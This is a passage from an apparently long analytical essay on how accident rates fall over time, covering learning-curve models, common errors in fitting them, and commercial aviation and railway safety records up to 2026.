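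The same ambiguity appears in research on manufacturing costs, which has far more data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the costs and output of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They made forecasts for various past dates using only the data available by then, and checked them against what happened. Wright's power law did best, but a plain exponential in time was close behind, because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. A formula that used both time and experience fitted past data well but forecast badly. When two explanatory variables rise together, a fit can attribute the fall in costs to them in almost any proportion.

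Irregular growth in experience makes it possible to separate its effect from that of outside technological progress. Lafond and colleagues show that the more this growth fluctuates, the more precisely the effect of experience can be estimated. Cumulative totals rarely fluctuate much, because even a terrible year only adds less than usual to a large sum. War is an exception. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American production in the Second World War, when demand for military goods had little to do with their price and output was only weakly tied to the date. It finds that experience and outside technological progress each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. Accident rates may not divide in the same way, but both factors probably matter.

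The pandemic was a small experiment of this kind for aviation. According to Gallagher, the risk per boarding was 1 in 11.1 million from January 2018 to February 2020 and 1 in 17 million from then to the end of 2022, a fall of 35%. The midpoints of the two periods are 2.5 years apart, so the time trend predicts a fall of 17%. If traffic had halved, the experience formula with b = 1 would predict about 9%. The time trend's prediction is slightly closer, but with so few crashes in either period the difference could easily be luck.

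The size of the fall in Barnett's series is another reason to doubt that flying experience alone explains it. Even at b = 0.6, the top of the range NIST regards as typical for test programmes, a 39-fold fall would need cumulative boardings to have grown about 450-fold since the early 1970s, which they surely haven't. Either airlines learned unusually well from each flight, or they also benefited from progress elsewhere, for instance in electronics and weather forecasting.

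The distinction becomes important when an industry stops growing. In the same example, with 8% growth and b = 1, the accumulated total equals about 13 years of current traffic. If traffic then stays level, the total takes another 13 years to double, then 26, then 52, and the risk, which had halved every nine years, takes equally long to halve. After a century the risk has fallen by a factor of nine, compared with more than 2,000 if growth had continued.

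Air traffic can't grow forever. At 8% a year, it would multiply by more than 10³³ in a thousand years. So if experience is the real cause of the decline in accident rates, that decline must eventually become slower than exponential, however well an exponential fits the data so far.

### Duffey and Saull's universal curve

Duffey and Saull (2003), in *Errors in technological systems*, pooled records from many fields, covering up to about 200 years, and concluded that all of them follow universal learning curves with a minimum error rate. Duffey's 2009 list includes injuries in American coal mines, deaths in recreational boats, oil spills at sea, cataract operations in Canada, rocket launches, and the interception of German V-1 flying bombs in 1944.

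To put such different things on one graph, Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, rescales both axes:

E* = (rate − floor) / (start − floor)

N* = experience / maximum experience

E* is the share of the removable error that remains, and N* is the share of the total experience gained so far. The best fit to about 800 data points is E* = e^(−3N*).

Rescaling is a legitimate way to compare shapes, but here it produces much of the agreement between the records and the curve. If the lowest rate in a record comes at the end and serves as the floor, the record has to start at E* = 1 and finish at E* = 0, whatever happened in the industry. A rate that fell by half and one that fell a hundredfold then start and finish at the same points, so the comparison tests only how the curve bends between them. Many curves that fall quickly and then slowly would pass that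 test. A straight line would fail, since it is at 0.5 halfway along, where Duffey's curve is at 0.22.

Barnett's series does reasonably well on this test. If we take the latest risk as the floor and use time in place of experience, the second, third and fourth values rescale to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.11, while Duffey's curve gives 0.53, 0.28 and 0.15. But we assumed that floor in order to rescale the values, and the series itself shows no sign of having reached one.

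Duffey unintentionally provides an even clearer example. He takes experiments in which people practised typesetting, writing upside down or tossing balls at a target. Psychologists had described the results with power laws. After rescaling, these power laws lie close to e^(−3N*), which Duffey calls "an extraordinary fact" and counts as independent support. A simpler explanation is that power laws and exponentials look too similar on the rescaled graph to tell apart.

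The curve isn't universal either. The 2003 paper includes data on medical errors and shipping losses, but Duffey later lists both as systems without significant learning. Ships were lost at a nearly constant rate of about one per thousand ship-years from 1800 to 1950 and again from 1972 to 1997, even though shipbuilding changed enormously. The measure of experience also varies. Duffey (2011) uses flight hours for aircraft, outage length for power grids, and the number of launches multiplied by burn time for rockets. Each choice may be sensible, but being free to choose the measure makes it easier to find a good fit.

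Other tests for learning have had mixed results. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA study, examined 14 sets of equipment failures. In nine, the failure rate dropped steeply and then stayed at a substantial level, which is evidence for a floor. Four showed no improvement. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning in the history of nuclear accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used.

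The claimed minimum rate has held up worst. Duffey puts it at about one event per 200,000 hours of experience, partly on the basis of fatal airline accidents. IATA's rate for 2021–2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Even if every flight had lasted only an hour, that would be 1/28 of his minimum. The 2011 slides also show the 200,000-hour figure on a graph of aircraft near misses, where it is more plausible. Some industries may well have a minimum rate, but one number can't be the minimum for near misses, boiler failures and crashes.

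### Common errors in fitting

The choice of years can change the result considerably. Barnett's first three values give a halving time of 10.6 years, and the last three give 7.5. Extending the first three in 1998 would have given a predicted risk of 1 in 7.9 million for 2018–22, but the actual figure was 1 in 13.7 million. Someone who looked only at the slow improvement in the decade to 1988–97 might have concluded that the risk was approaching its floor.

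A closer fit does not show that the years were better chosen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into space, finds that Wright's law explains 79% of the variation over the whole record and 95% since about 2000. The better fit in the later years may reflect a real change in the industry. But an analyst who tries enough starting years will find one with an excellent fit, so it is better to choose the starting year in advance or report the results for several.

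A few large accidents can also create or hide a trend. By MIT's count, 12 people died in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018, a 39-fold rise, as large as the fall in risk since the 1970s. This is why Barnett compares decades. Even five years can be too short for the safest countries. In the two safer groups, 153 passengers died in 2018–22, 123 of them on one China Eastern flight, according to MIT. Without that crash, the risk in those countries would have been about 1 in 400 million instead of 1 in 80 million. One way to check for this problem is to fit the same curve to the number of fatal accidents and see whether the trend remains.

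Cumulative rates, such as those on a Duane plot, have the opposite problem and react too slowly. If a system fails 100 times in its first 1,000 hours and 10 times in the next 1,000, its cumulative rate is 55 per thousand hours. If it then fails 20 times in the third 1,000 hours, its current rate has doubled, but its cumulative rate still falls to about 43, so the plot shows improvement even though the system got worse.

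Finally, the thing counted may change while its name stays the same, either because its definition changes or because the mix of activity shifts. According to MIT's figures, the risk per boarding in 2008–17 was 1 in 33.1 million in the safest group of countries and 1 in 1.2 million in the most dangerous. Suppose the safest group's share of boardings rose from 80% to 90%, with the most dangerous group making up the rest. The combined risk would fall by 42% without flying becoming safer in any country, and a curve fitted to the total would make the whole fall look like learning.

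## Commercial aviation: what brought the risk down and where it stands

Barnett's figures show the risk of flying halving about every nine years but don't separate the causes. Airlines bought better aircraft, and pilots, controllers and mechanics got better at using the aircraft they had. Separating the causes matters for forecasting because replacing a fleet lowers the accident rate only until the last old aircraft has retired.

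Manufacturers' records go back a little further than Barnett's, to the start of the jet age. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures from 1959 to 2025, excluding jets built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. The fatal accident rate dropped steeply in the first ten years, but the early figures are reliable only as averages over many years. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts 1.8 million airline jet flights in 1965, so one extra fatal accident that year would have added 0.56 per million flights to the rate, about six times the rate for 2025.

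Neither company covers the earlier propeller airliners, so their records can't show how much the jet engine itself improved safety. It surely helped, because the main parts of a piston engine reverse direction thousands of times a minute, while those of a turbine spin in one direction. In 2016–25, engine failure was the main cause of only 2 of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's record.

### Better aircraft or better operation

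Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives each generation's fatal accident rate over the ten years ending with the last year in which that generation made more than a million flights.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Jet engines, simple autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
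| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, computerised navigation | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

The rate falls 60-fold from the first row to the last, but better aircraft explain only part of the drop, because the rows come from different decades. A 707 in the 1970s also had worse weather forecasts, worse radar coverage and less thoroughly trained crews than an A320 has today. Only generations 3 and 4 cover the same ten years, and the rate for generation 3 is about 3.5 times the rate for generation 4. If we leave out accidents that killed only people on the ground, the rates are 0.13 and 0.02, a more than sixfold difference.

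Airbus attributes much of this gap to fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces and block commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. According to Airbus, fatal accidents from loss of control are 91% less common in generation 4 than in generation 3, and generation 4 has had none in the past decade. The protection depends on accurate sensor readings. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers turned off stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

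Boeing's figures for individual models make the advantage of fly-by-wire look smaller. They count hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing. The original A320 family, which is generation 4, has had 0.17 hull losses per million departures. Airbus puts the 737s of both the 1980s and the late 1990s in generation 3, but the rate is 0.88 for the older ones and 0.16 for the newer ones. So part of the gap between the generations comes from the older generation 3 aircraft and from the two 737 MAX crashes. Comparing the A320 with the late-1990s 737 is somewhat unfair to the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Newer designs aren't always safer. The MD-11, which entered service in 1990, has had 3.41 hull losses per million departures, almost three times the rate of the Boeing 727 from 1964.

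Airbus aircraft make 79% of generation 4 flights, so the company has an interest in the result of the comparison. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025 because investigators haven't yet classified its cause. The aircraft was a generation 4 Boeing 787, and including the crash would raise that generation's rate from 0.04 to nearly 0.05.

A rough calculation suggests that fleet renewal could explain most of the decline since 2005. In that year, generation 2 jets made about 10% of jet flights, generation 3 made 68% and generation 4 made 22%. By 2025, generation 2 had practically gone, and the other two made 41% and 59%. If each generation had kept the rate in the table throughout, the change in the mix alone would have cut the overall rate by 62%, from 0.22 to 0.08 per million. The actual yearly rate fell by 77%, from 0.39 to 0.09. The 62% is probably an upper limit, because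 it includes the effects of differences in training and maintenance between airlines. Those still flying generation 2 jets in 2005 probably had the least money for both.

On the same figures, replacing all older aircraft with generation 4 would halve the overall rate, from 0.08 to 0.04. That equals about nine years of improvement at Barnett's trend. Any further reduction would have to come from a fifth generation of aircraft or from better operation.

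### How airliners stopped flying into the ground

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without losing control. Usually they don't know where they are or how high the ground is beneath them. An ordinary altimeter shows height above sea level, so it doesn't warn them of a hill ahead.

In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew and the controllers had understood the approach clearance differently. The US regulator worked on the wording of clearances, but it also required a ground-proximity warning system, which would help whatever the reason for the mistake. The system uses radio to measure the height above the ground directly below, and sounds an alarm if that height is shrinking too fast.

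The device could not detect terrain ahead of the aircraft, and over steep mountains the ground below may give little sign of a cliff in front. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines 757 became confused about their position while descending at night towards Cali, Colombia. The alarm sounded about twelve seconds before the aircraft hit a mountain, too late for the crew to climb over it, and 159 people died.

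The successor, called a terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the world's terrain and can warn of a mountain well before the aircraft reaches it. US airliners had to carry it by 2005. Airbus reports that over the past 20 years, the share of jet flights made by aircraft with both this system and computerised navigation rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal accidents of this type fell by 94%. Only one of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's record for 2016–25 was of this type.

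The spread of the equipment could explain the 94% fall by itself only if the equipment works almost perfectly. Airbus puts the rate of controlled flight into terrain 87% lower in generation 3 than in generation 2. If that is how much the equipment helps, raising its share of flights from 68% to 99% would have cut the rate by about two-thirds. If equipped aircraft never flew into the ground, the cut would have been 97%. If the equipment is not that effective, something else improved at the same time. Likely candidates are satellite navigation and approaches that descend at a steady angle instead of in steps.

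This type of accident is now rare but still happens. IATA reports that the Antonov that crashed in 2025 with 48 people aboard flew into the ground about 15 km short of the runway. Both manufacturers' statistics exclude it because it was a Soviet-designed turboprop. The terrain warnings that help prevent these accidents also depend on accurate position data, which people have begun to interfere with. IATA recorded 67% more jamming of satellite navigation in 2025 than in 2023, and nearly three times as many cases of spoofing, in which a transmitter feeds the aircraft a false position. A wrong position can prevent a real terrain warning or trigger a false one, and crews who hear many false alarms may start to distrust the warnings.

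Getting from the first requirement to near-elimination took about half a century, most of it spent improving the device and getting it into aircraft. Work on runway overruns is at a much earlier stage. Since 2007, Airbus has offered systems that warn crews when they are going to run out of runway, but only 18% of the fleet has Airbus's version. Running off the runway remains the main cause of hull losses. Together with touchdowns short of the runway and very hard landings, it caused 6 of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's data for 2016–25, the same number as loss of control.

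### Collisions, crews and cabins

Collision-avoidance equipment followed a similar path. After a DC-9 and a small private aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986, the United States required the equipment on larger airliners by the end of 1993. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, and if two aircraft are likely to collide, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Only one of the 31 fatal accidents Boeing counted in 2016–25 was a mid-air collision, the one near Washington. It happened a few hundred feet above the ground, where the equipment is designed not to give these instructions.

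Crew resource management trains crews to share information and junior members to challenge a captain. One of the accidents that led to it happened in 1978, when a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. The engines stopped, and ten people died. According to Airbus, this training became standard practice during the 1980s. Its effect is hard to measure from accident rates because airlines were also buying generation 3 aircraft when they adopted it.

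Flight simulators let pilots practise the most dangerous exercises, such as engine fires and stalls, on the ground. Fewer people die while training, which is at least one measurable benefit. Boeing counts 42 fatal accidents since 1959 on flights made for training, testing, demonstration or moving empty aircraft, none of them in 2016–25. Simulators can't explain the whole change, since the category includes more than training.

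Accidents that destroy an aircraft have also become less deadly. Boeing records 966 hull losses for 1959–2015, of which 51% killed someone. For 2016–25 it records 81, of which 24, or 30%, did. Regulators required fire-resistant seat cushions, stronger seats and floor lighting that leads to the exits, and manufacturers have to demonstrate that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. In February 2025, a regional jet hit the runway hard in Toronto and flipped over, and all 80 people on board survived.

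Some of this improvement may be an accounting effect. As Airbus points out, damage that would be worth repairing on a new aircraft can be enough to write off an old one. If more of today's hull losses are old aircraft with modest damage, the share of hull losses that are fatal would fall even if cabins were no safer.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

IATA's fatal accident rate fell by 37% in nine years, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. At that pace, the rate halves about every 13 years, more slowly than in Barnett's series. Boeing's rate for jets alone fell by 60% between 2006–15 and 2016–25, a halving time of less than eight years. Part of the difference is that IATA also counts turboprops. They made fewer than a tenth of the flights in 2025 but had four of the eight fatal accidents, so a turboprop flight was about nine times as likely as a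 jet flight to end in a fatal accident.

Jets had an unusually good year in 2023. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal accidents and one hull loss that year, then four fatal accidents and 12 hull losses in 2024. Jets had four fatal accidents again in 2025, if we include the Air India crash.

IATA's fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, well above the five-year average of 0.12. IATA singles out two accidents, Air India 171 and PSA 5342, the airliner in the Washington collision. They caused 77% of the deaths on board but only about half of the increase in risk. Over 38.7 million flights, a risk of 0.17 is equivalent to losing everyone on board about 6.6 flights, and these two crashes account for 2 of those. Without them, the 2025 risk would still have been about 0.12, twice the 2024 level.

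The five-year average was also 0.12 for 2015–19, so by this measure flying has not become safer in six years. On Barnett's trend, the average would have fallen by more than a third. Each average is based on only 20 to 25 full losses, but if the risk had really fallen that much, the chance of seeing no improvement would be somewhat less than one in ten. The average may well improve soon, because 2021, the worst of the five years at 0.22, is about to drop out of it.

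Investigators had not officially determined the cause of the Air India crash as of November 2026. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) reports that the fuel control switches moved to "cutoff" and the engines failed. The crew tried to restart them, but the aircraft was already too low. Investigators have not said publicly whether a person or a fault moved the switches. If a person moved them deliberately, the manufacturers' definitions would permanently exclude the crash from their accident rates, while Barnett's figures would include it. India's government told the Supreme Court in November that the investigation was nearly complete, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026).

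In January 2026, a turboprop on a fisheries-surveillance flight crashed in Indonesia, killing all ten people aboard. On 22 March, a regional jet flying for Air Canada from Montreal hit a fire truck on the runway at New York's LaGuardia airport, and both pilots died. Flight Safety Australia reports that the truck was on its way to another aircraft. ICAO had recorded no accidents in 2025 involving something that shouldn't have been on the runway. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, published in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, took this as a sign that investment in runway safety was working. The investment may be working, but such accidents are so rare that one year without any is very weak evidence of that.

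### Learning from fewer accidents

Airlines learned about warning systems and crew training from crashes, which are now far rarer. In *The Safety Paradox*, IATA's safety director, Mark Searle, reports one accident per 268,703 flights in 2005 and one per 760,000 in 2025. His main concern is that many countries now have so few accidents that they seem to have lost the capacity to investigate them. Only 63% of the accidents in 2019–23 led to a report that met the country's treaty obligations.

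IATA counted an average of 44 accidents a year in 2021–25, so at that completion rate about 28 a year get a proper report. Finishing every report would increase the number available to learn from by more than half. Missing reports also weaken the statistics. IATA puts a growing number of accidents into a category called "other end state" because too little has been published to classify them, and analysts can't use those accidents to look for the next common cause. Much of this can be fixed. Searle points to new international rules that make it easier for a country to hand an investigation to another state or a regional body, and to a shared IATA database of safety recommendations.

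Safety departments can also learn from precursors, events that could have led to a severe accident but were stopped in time. In flight-data monitoring, an airline copies the recordings from its routine flights, and software flags flights that exceeded a limit, for instance by landing too fast or too far along the runway. If long landings cluster at one airport, the airline can change its approach procedure there before a plane overruns the runway. Crews and controllers also report mistakes that no recorder would catch. An event that happens once in 10,000 flights happens nearly 4,000 times a year worldwide, whereas there were 51 accidents in 2025. Boeing says it is putting more resources into studying flights that ended safely, to understand what went right.

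Precursors are a good substitute for accidents when we know how one leads to the other. An aircraft that touches down too far along the runway has less room to stop, so reducing late touchdowns should reduce overruns. The link is less certain elsewhere. Barnett found that minor accidents to US jets doubled while the deadliest became much rarer. Routine data are also least helpful for failures that give no warning. If both engines lose their fuel seconds after take-off, there may have been no earlier near miss, leaving investigators with no useful evidence until the accident.

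## Railways and automatic train protection

An express train can need more than a kilometre to stop, which is often further than its driver can see. Drivers therefore depend on signals, and much of the history of railway safety is about making sure that the signals are right and that drivers obey them. Over about 150 years, railways added layers of equipment for this, each of which dealt with a mistake that the earlier layers still allowed.

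### From block signalling to automatic braking

Staff on the first railways kept trains apart by holding each one until several minutes after the last had left, which didn't help if the earlier train had broken down out of sight. Block signalling divides the line into sections and admits only one train to a section at a time. At first it relied on signallers telling each other by telegraph when a section was clear, so it failed if a signaller forgot a train. At Quintinshill in Scotland in 1915, signallers forgot a train standing outside their own signal box, and the collisions that followed killed more than 200 people. Track circuits, which detect a train electrically through its wheels, later removed most of this danger.

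Interlocking connects the signals to each other and to the points (the movable rails at a junction) so that a signaller can't clear two conflicting routes at once. It can't protect against a fault in its own wiring. In 1988 a stray wire kept a signal near Clapham Junction in London from turning red, and 35 people died.

In 1889, an excursion train stalled on a hill at Armagh in Ireland, and its crew uncoupled the rear carriages, whose brakes did not work without the engine. The carriages rolled back into the following train and killed about 80 people. A law passed the same year let the government require passenger lines to use block signalling, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes, which act on every carriage and come on by themselves if the train breaks apart. None of these measures stops a train if the driver misses a red signal.

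Warning systems came next. Britain's Automatic Warning System rings a bell in the cab when the signal ahead is green and sounds a horn when it is any other colour, as The Nightly's *Bedford train crash* (2026) explains. If the driver doesn't press a button to cancel the horn in time, the brakes come on. The horn is the same for yellow and red, so a driver who cancels it again and again on a busy line may cancel it for a red signal out of habit and drive on.

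A train stop brakes a train without any action by the driver. On the London Underground and the New York subway, an arm beside the rail rises when the signal is red and trips a brake valve on any train that passes. But braking starts only at the signal, so there has to be enough empty track beyond it for the train to stop. Leaving that much track empty is practical on a metro but much less so on a main line where trains run at 200 km/h.

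Automatic train protection brakes a train when it passes a stop signal or exceeds a safe speed. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), an onboard computer receives limits on the train's speed and how far it may go, either from transponders in the track or by radio. It calculates the latest moment the train can start braking to stay within those limits, and brakes if the driver hasn't. Positive Train Control in the United States does much the same. Congress required it after a head-on collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008, and the railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline.

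Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) is simpler and checks the train only at certain places, leaving the driver unsupervised between them. One pair of transmitters before a signal triggers the brakes if a train approaches too fast, and another pair at the signal triggers them if a train passes it at red. Even the continuous systems depend on wheel grip and correct information about the line ahead, and they can't repair a broken rail or keep a car off a level crossing.

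### How much train protection explains in Europe

The best long-run estimates come from Andrew Evans, whose comparisons of British and US railways appeared earlier. *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (Evans, 2011) presents a new list of fatal collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 1980 to 2009, and calculates their rate per train-kilometre. From 1990 the rate fell 6.3% a year, with a 95% interval of 3.9% to 8.7%. At that pace it halved about every 11 years, though the data are consistent with anything from 8 to 18 years. By 2009 the rate was 1.35 per billion train-kilometres, or about six fatal accidents a year.

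Deaths per fatal accident averaged 4.1 and showed no long-term trend, so the whole decline in deaths came from having fewer fatal accidents. Stronger carriages may still have helped. If a carriage protects everyone in a crash that would once have killed one person, that crash no longer counts as a fatal accident, and the average for the remaining accidents need not fall.

Evans found no change in the mix of causes up to 2009. The most common cause throughout was a signal passed at danger (SPAD), in which a train passes a red signal without permission. In a slightly later count, Evans attributed to SPADs 35 of the 86 accidents with known causes in the 1990s (41%) and 26 of the 81 in 2000–2010 (32%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

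With another decade of data, a later Evans paper found that the accident rate fell about 6% a year from 1990 to 2019 and that the SPAD share fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, according to ETSC's summary, *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021). Evans attributes the change to the spread of train protection. For 1990–2017, Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, put the decline in the accident rate at 5.4% a year. That is well inside the first study's interval, so there is little reason to think that progress had slowed.

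These figures give a rough estimate of how much train protection contributed. The midpoints of the two decades are 20 years apart, so with a decline of 6% a year, 100 accidents in the 1990s become 29 in the 2010s for the same traffic. SPADs caused 40 of the 100 and about 6 of the 29, a fall of 85%. Accidents with other causes fell from 60 to 23, or by 62%. Train protection accounts for nearly half of the total fall if SPAD accidents would not have declined at all without it, but only about an eighth if they would have declined as fast as the others anyway. Both estimates leave out speeding accidents, which train protection also prevents.

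### Britain before and after TPWS

Britain fitted TPWS across its whole network within about two years, so it offers better evidence for choosing between those two answers. British Rail had planned to install full automatic train protection, but the government decided against it in 1995 because of the cost. Two years later, at Southall in west London, an express passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express's warning system was out of order, and its trial protection equipment was switched off.

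On 5 October 1999, a few kilometres up the same line at Ladbroke Grove, a local train passed a red signal and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31 people. The warning horn had sounded, and the driver had cancelled it. Drivers had passed that signal at red eight times in the previous six years, partly because it was hard to see.

Evans had just finished *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000) when the Ladbroke Grove collision happened. He left the text unchanged to avoid writing with hindsight, and added a postscript. Even with Ladbroke Grove included, he estimated just under four deaths a year in train accidents, so that one collision had killed as many people as would be expected in eight years.

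Regulations made that summer already required TPWS, and the railways installed it in 2002 and 2003. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists all 81 fatal collisions, derailments and buffer overruns from 1967 to 2019 and sorts them by whether full automatic train protection would have prevented them. The table groups these figures into longer periods. In a conflicting movement, a train passes a red signal into the path of another train at a junction or on a single line.

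| Fatal accidents per billion train-km (number) | SPAD, conflicting movement | Other preventable | Not preventable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–76 | 0.9 (4) | 2.7 (12) | 5.2 (23) | 8.8 (39) |
| 1977–86 | 1.0 (4) | 1.0 (4) | 3.2 (13) | 5.1 (21) |
| 1987–96 | 1.2 (5) | 0.2 (1) | 2.3 (10) | 3.7 (16) |
| 1997–2001 | 0.8 (2) | 0 | 0.4 (1) | 1.2 (3) |
| 2002–19 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (2) | 0.2 (2) |

Most of the fall came before TPWS. In Evans's five-year figures, the total rate fell from 11.1 in 1967–71 to 1.2 in 1997–2001, or about 7% a year. He estimates a decline of 7.4% a year over the whole 53 years. The largest part of the fall was in accidents that train protection could not have prevented. Welded rails, more track circuits and the retirement of old freight wagons probably account for much of that.

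In the first column, collisions after a SPAD at a junction stayed at about one per billion train-kilometres for 35 years while everything around them improved, and then they stopped. If they had been equally likely per train-kilometre throughout, the chance that all 15 would happen before 2002 is about 1 in 1,900. TPWS may not account for the whole change, since the railways also withdrew their oldest and weakest carriages at about that time and were managing drivers more carefully. But nothing else in the record had any visible effect on this type of accident.

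In Britain, for the accidents that TPWS targeted, the more generous of the two European answers looks right. Without TPWS or something like it, the overall decline would have levelled off. At the old rate and 2019 traffic, these collisions alone would happen about 0.6 times a year, more than three times Evans's estimate of 0.17 for all fatal train accidents. The British total is the sum of several hazards that disappeared at different times and for different reasons, although a smooth exponential fits it fairly well. General safety improvements did not reduce one of these hazards at all, and it fell only after engineers built a device to prevent it.

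Evans puts the cost of TPWS at £550 million and its safety benefits over 20 years at £99 million. The US government estimated that Positive Train Control would cost $13.2 billion and bring $0.7 billion in safety benefits. The return is poor because drivers already obey nearly every signal, so even a very good device has few accidents left to prevent. Lawmakers in both countries required the systems anyway. A forecast that extends the decline in accident rates for many more decades assumes that future lawmakers will keep paying more for each life saved.

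### The record to 2026

Train collisions now cause very few of the deaths on European railways. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) counts 750 people killed in 2024, down 40% from 2010, not including 2,357 suicides. Of the 750, 492 were on the tracks without permission, 191 were using level crossings and 16 were passengers. Perfect train protection on every line would have prevented at most 2% of these deaths. Serious level-crossing accidents have also been much harder to reduce. In Evans's European data, their rate per train-kilometre did not change between 1990 and 2009.

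The number of accidents has been rising. The International Union of Railways (UIC) reports 1,660 significant accidents among its members in 2020 and 2,018 in 2024, an increase of 21.5% (*Railway safety indicators for 2024*, 2025). These are counts, not rates, and 2020 is an especially poor baseline because the pandemic had sharply reduced rail travel. The EU's total for 2024 was still about a third below that of 2010. More worryingly, Eurostat reports that collisions rose 53% between 2021 and 2024 while derailments fell 21%. Returning traffic must explain part of the rise in collisions, but it can't explain why the two moved in opposite directions.

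The 2023 collision near Tempe in Greece happened on a line without the modern layers of protection. On 28 February, a station master at Larissa sent a passenger train onto the track that a freight train was using in the other direction. The trains ran towards each other for about twelve minutes before they collided, killing 57 people. Greece had bought ETCS equipment, but it wasn't operating there, and neither was the remote signalling that would have shown controllers where the trains were. The line depended on staff talking to each other and remembering what they had done, much as railways did in the 1860s.

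On 18 January 2026, a high-speed train derailed near Adamuz, in Andalusia, Spain, and its rear carriages ended up in the path of an oncoming train. More than 40 people died. The line had automatic train protection that supervised train speeds continuously, but such systems can't prevent this kind of accident. Early findings pointed to a broken rail, and the second train arrived within seconds, too soon for any signal to stop it.

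Britain went more than twelve years without a fatal train accident of the kind Evans counts and has since had three. The first, at Carmont in Scotland in 2020, was a derailment on stones that heavy rain had washed out of a badly built drain. The second was a head-on collision on a single line near Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, which killed a passenger. The line has ETCS, a form of train protection that can apply the brakes but can't improve the wheels' grip on the rails. One train was supposed to wait in a passing loop but slid through it, and according to Rail UK's *RAIB provides update on Mid Wales passenger train collision* it travelled another 900 metres or so before the impact. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), by Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, found that the rails were slippery, though not exceptionally so for October. The equipment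 that drops sand under the wheels to improve their grip had not worked, and the train had approached the loop too fast for the conditions.

The third was at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026. A fault in one train's warning system applied its brakes and stopped it, and the signal behind it correctly turned red. *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* (White, 2026) reports that the next train passed that signal at 58 mph, then accelerated, and braked only ten seconds before impact. It hit the first train at 49 mph, according to *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (Railnews, 2026). The driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt.

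A working TPWS transmitter at the signal should have braked the train there, so presumably the signal had none or the equipment failed. Quite possibly it had none, because Britain fitted TPWS mainly at signals protecting junctions, and this one protected plain track. No driver's SPAD on plain track had led to a fatal collision in Britain since the mid-1980s, so leaving TPWS off such signals had seemed a sensible way to save money.

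Three accidents in seven years are more than the trend predicted. Extending Evans's curve from 2019 gives about 0.9 expected accidents, which makes the chance of three or more around 1 in 16. If the rate had stopped falling in 2019, the chance would be about 1 in 8. This is slight evidence of a slowdown, but far too little to establish one.

Precursors also suggest that drivers are making no fewer mistakes. ORR's *Rail safety* (2025), from the British regulator, counts 305 SPADs in the year to March 2025, up from a pandemic low of 203 and almost the same as before the pandemic. RSSB's *Britain's railways still safest in Europe*, from the industry's standards body, reports that the estimated risk from SPADs rose in 2018–19 from 34% to 63% of its 2006 level. SPADs in the EU had also stopped declining by 2021, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety Overview 2023* (2023),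 and more trains were running past the point beyond the signal where a collision becomes possible. If errors are as common as before and collisions are rarer, the equipment is preventing collisions, and the danger returns wherever it is missing or broken. In September 2026, ETCS near Welshpool, on the same line as Talerddig, had a wrong-side failure, which leaves a system less safe instead of stopping the trains. RAIB is conducting a preliminary examination.

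The clearest remaining gap in Britain's train protection is speeding through junctions. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes a series of incidents since 2022 in which drivers misread a junction signal, accelerated as if for the straight route and took the diverging track at two to three times its speed limit. One train nearly overturned, but nobody has died. Full train protection would prevent these incidents, but RAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Hall, calls its universal use in the UK "a very long way off".

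## Coal mining and industrial work in the United States and Britain

Roof bolts, probably the most important safety invention in American coal mining, took about twenty years to save many lives, whereas automatic train protection prevented collisions almost as soon as railways installed it. Roof bolts are steel rods that tie together the layers of rock above a tunnel, and American coal mines began using them widely in the late 1940s. Deaths then fell quickly, but mainly because the industry was cutting jobs. The miners who remained were in about as much danger in 1968 as they had been twenty years earlier.

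### American coal deaths since 1900

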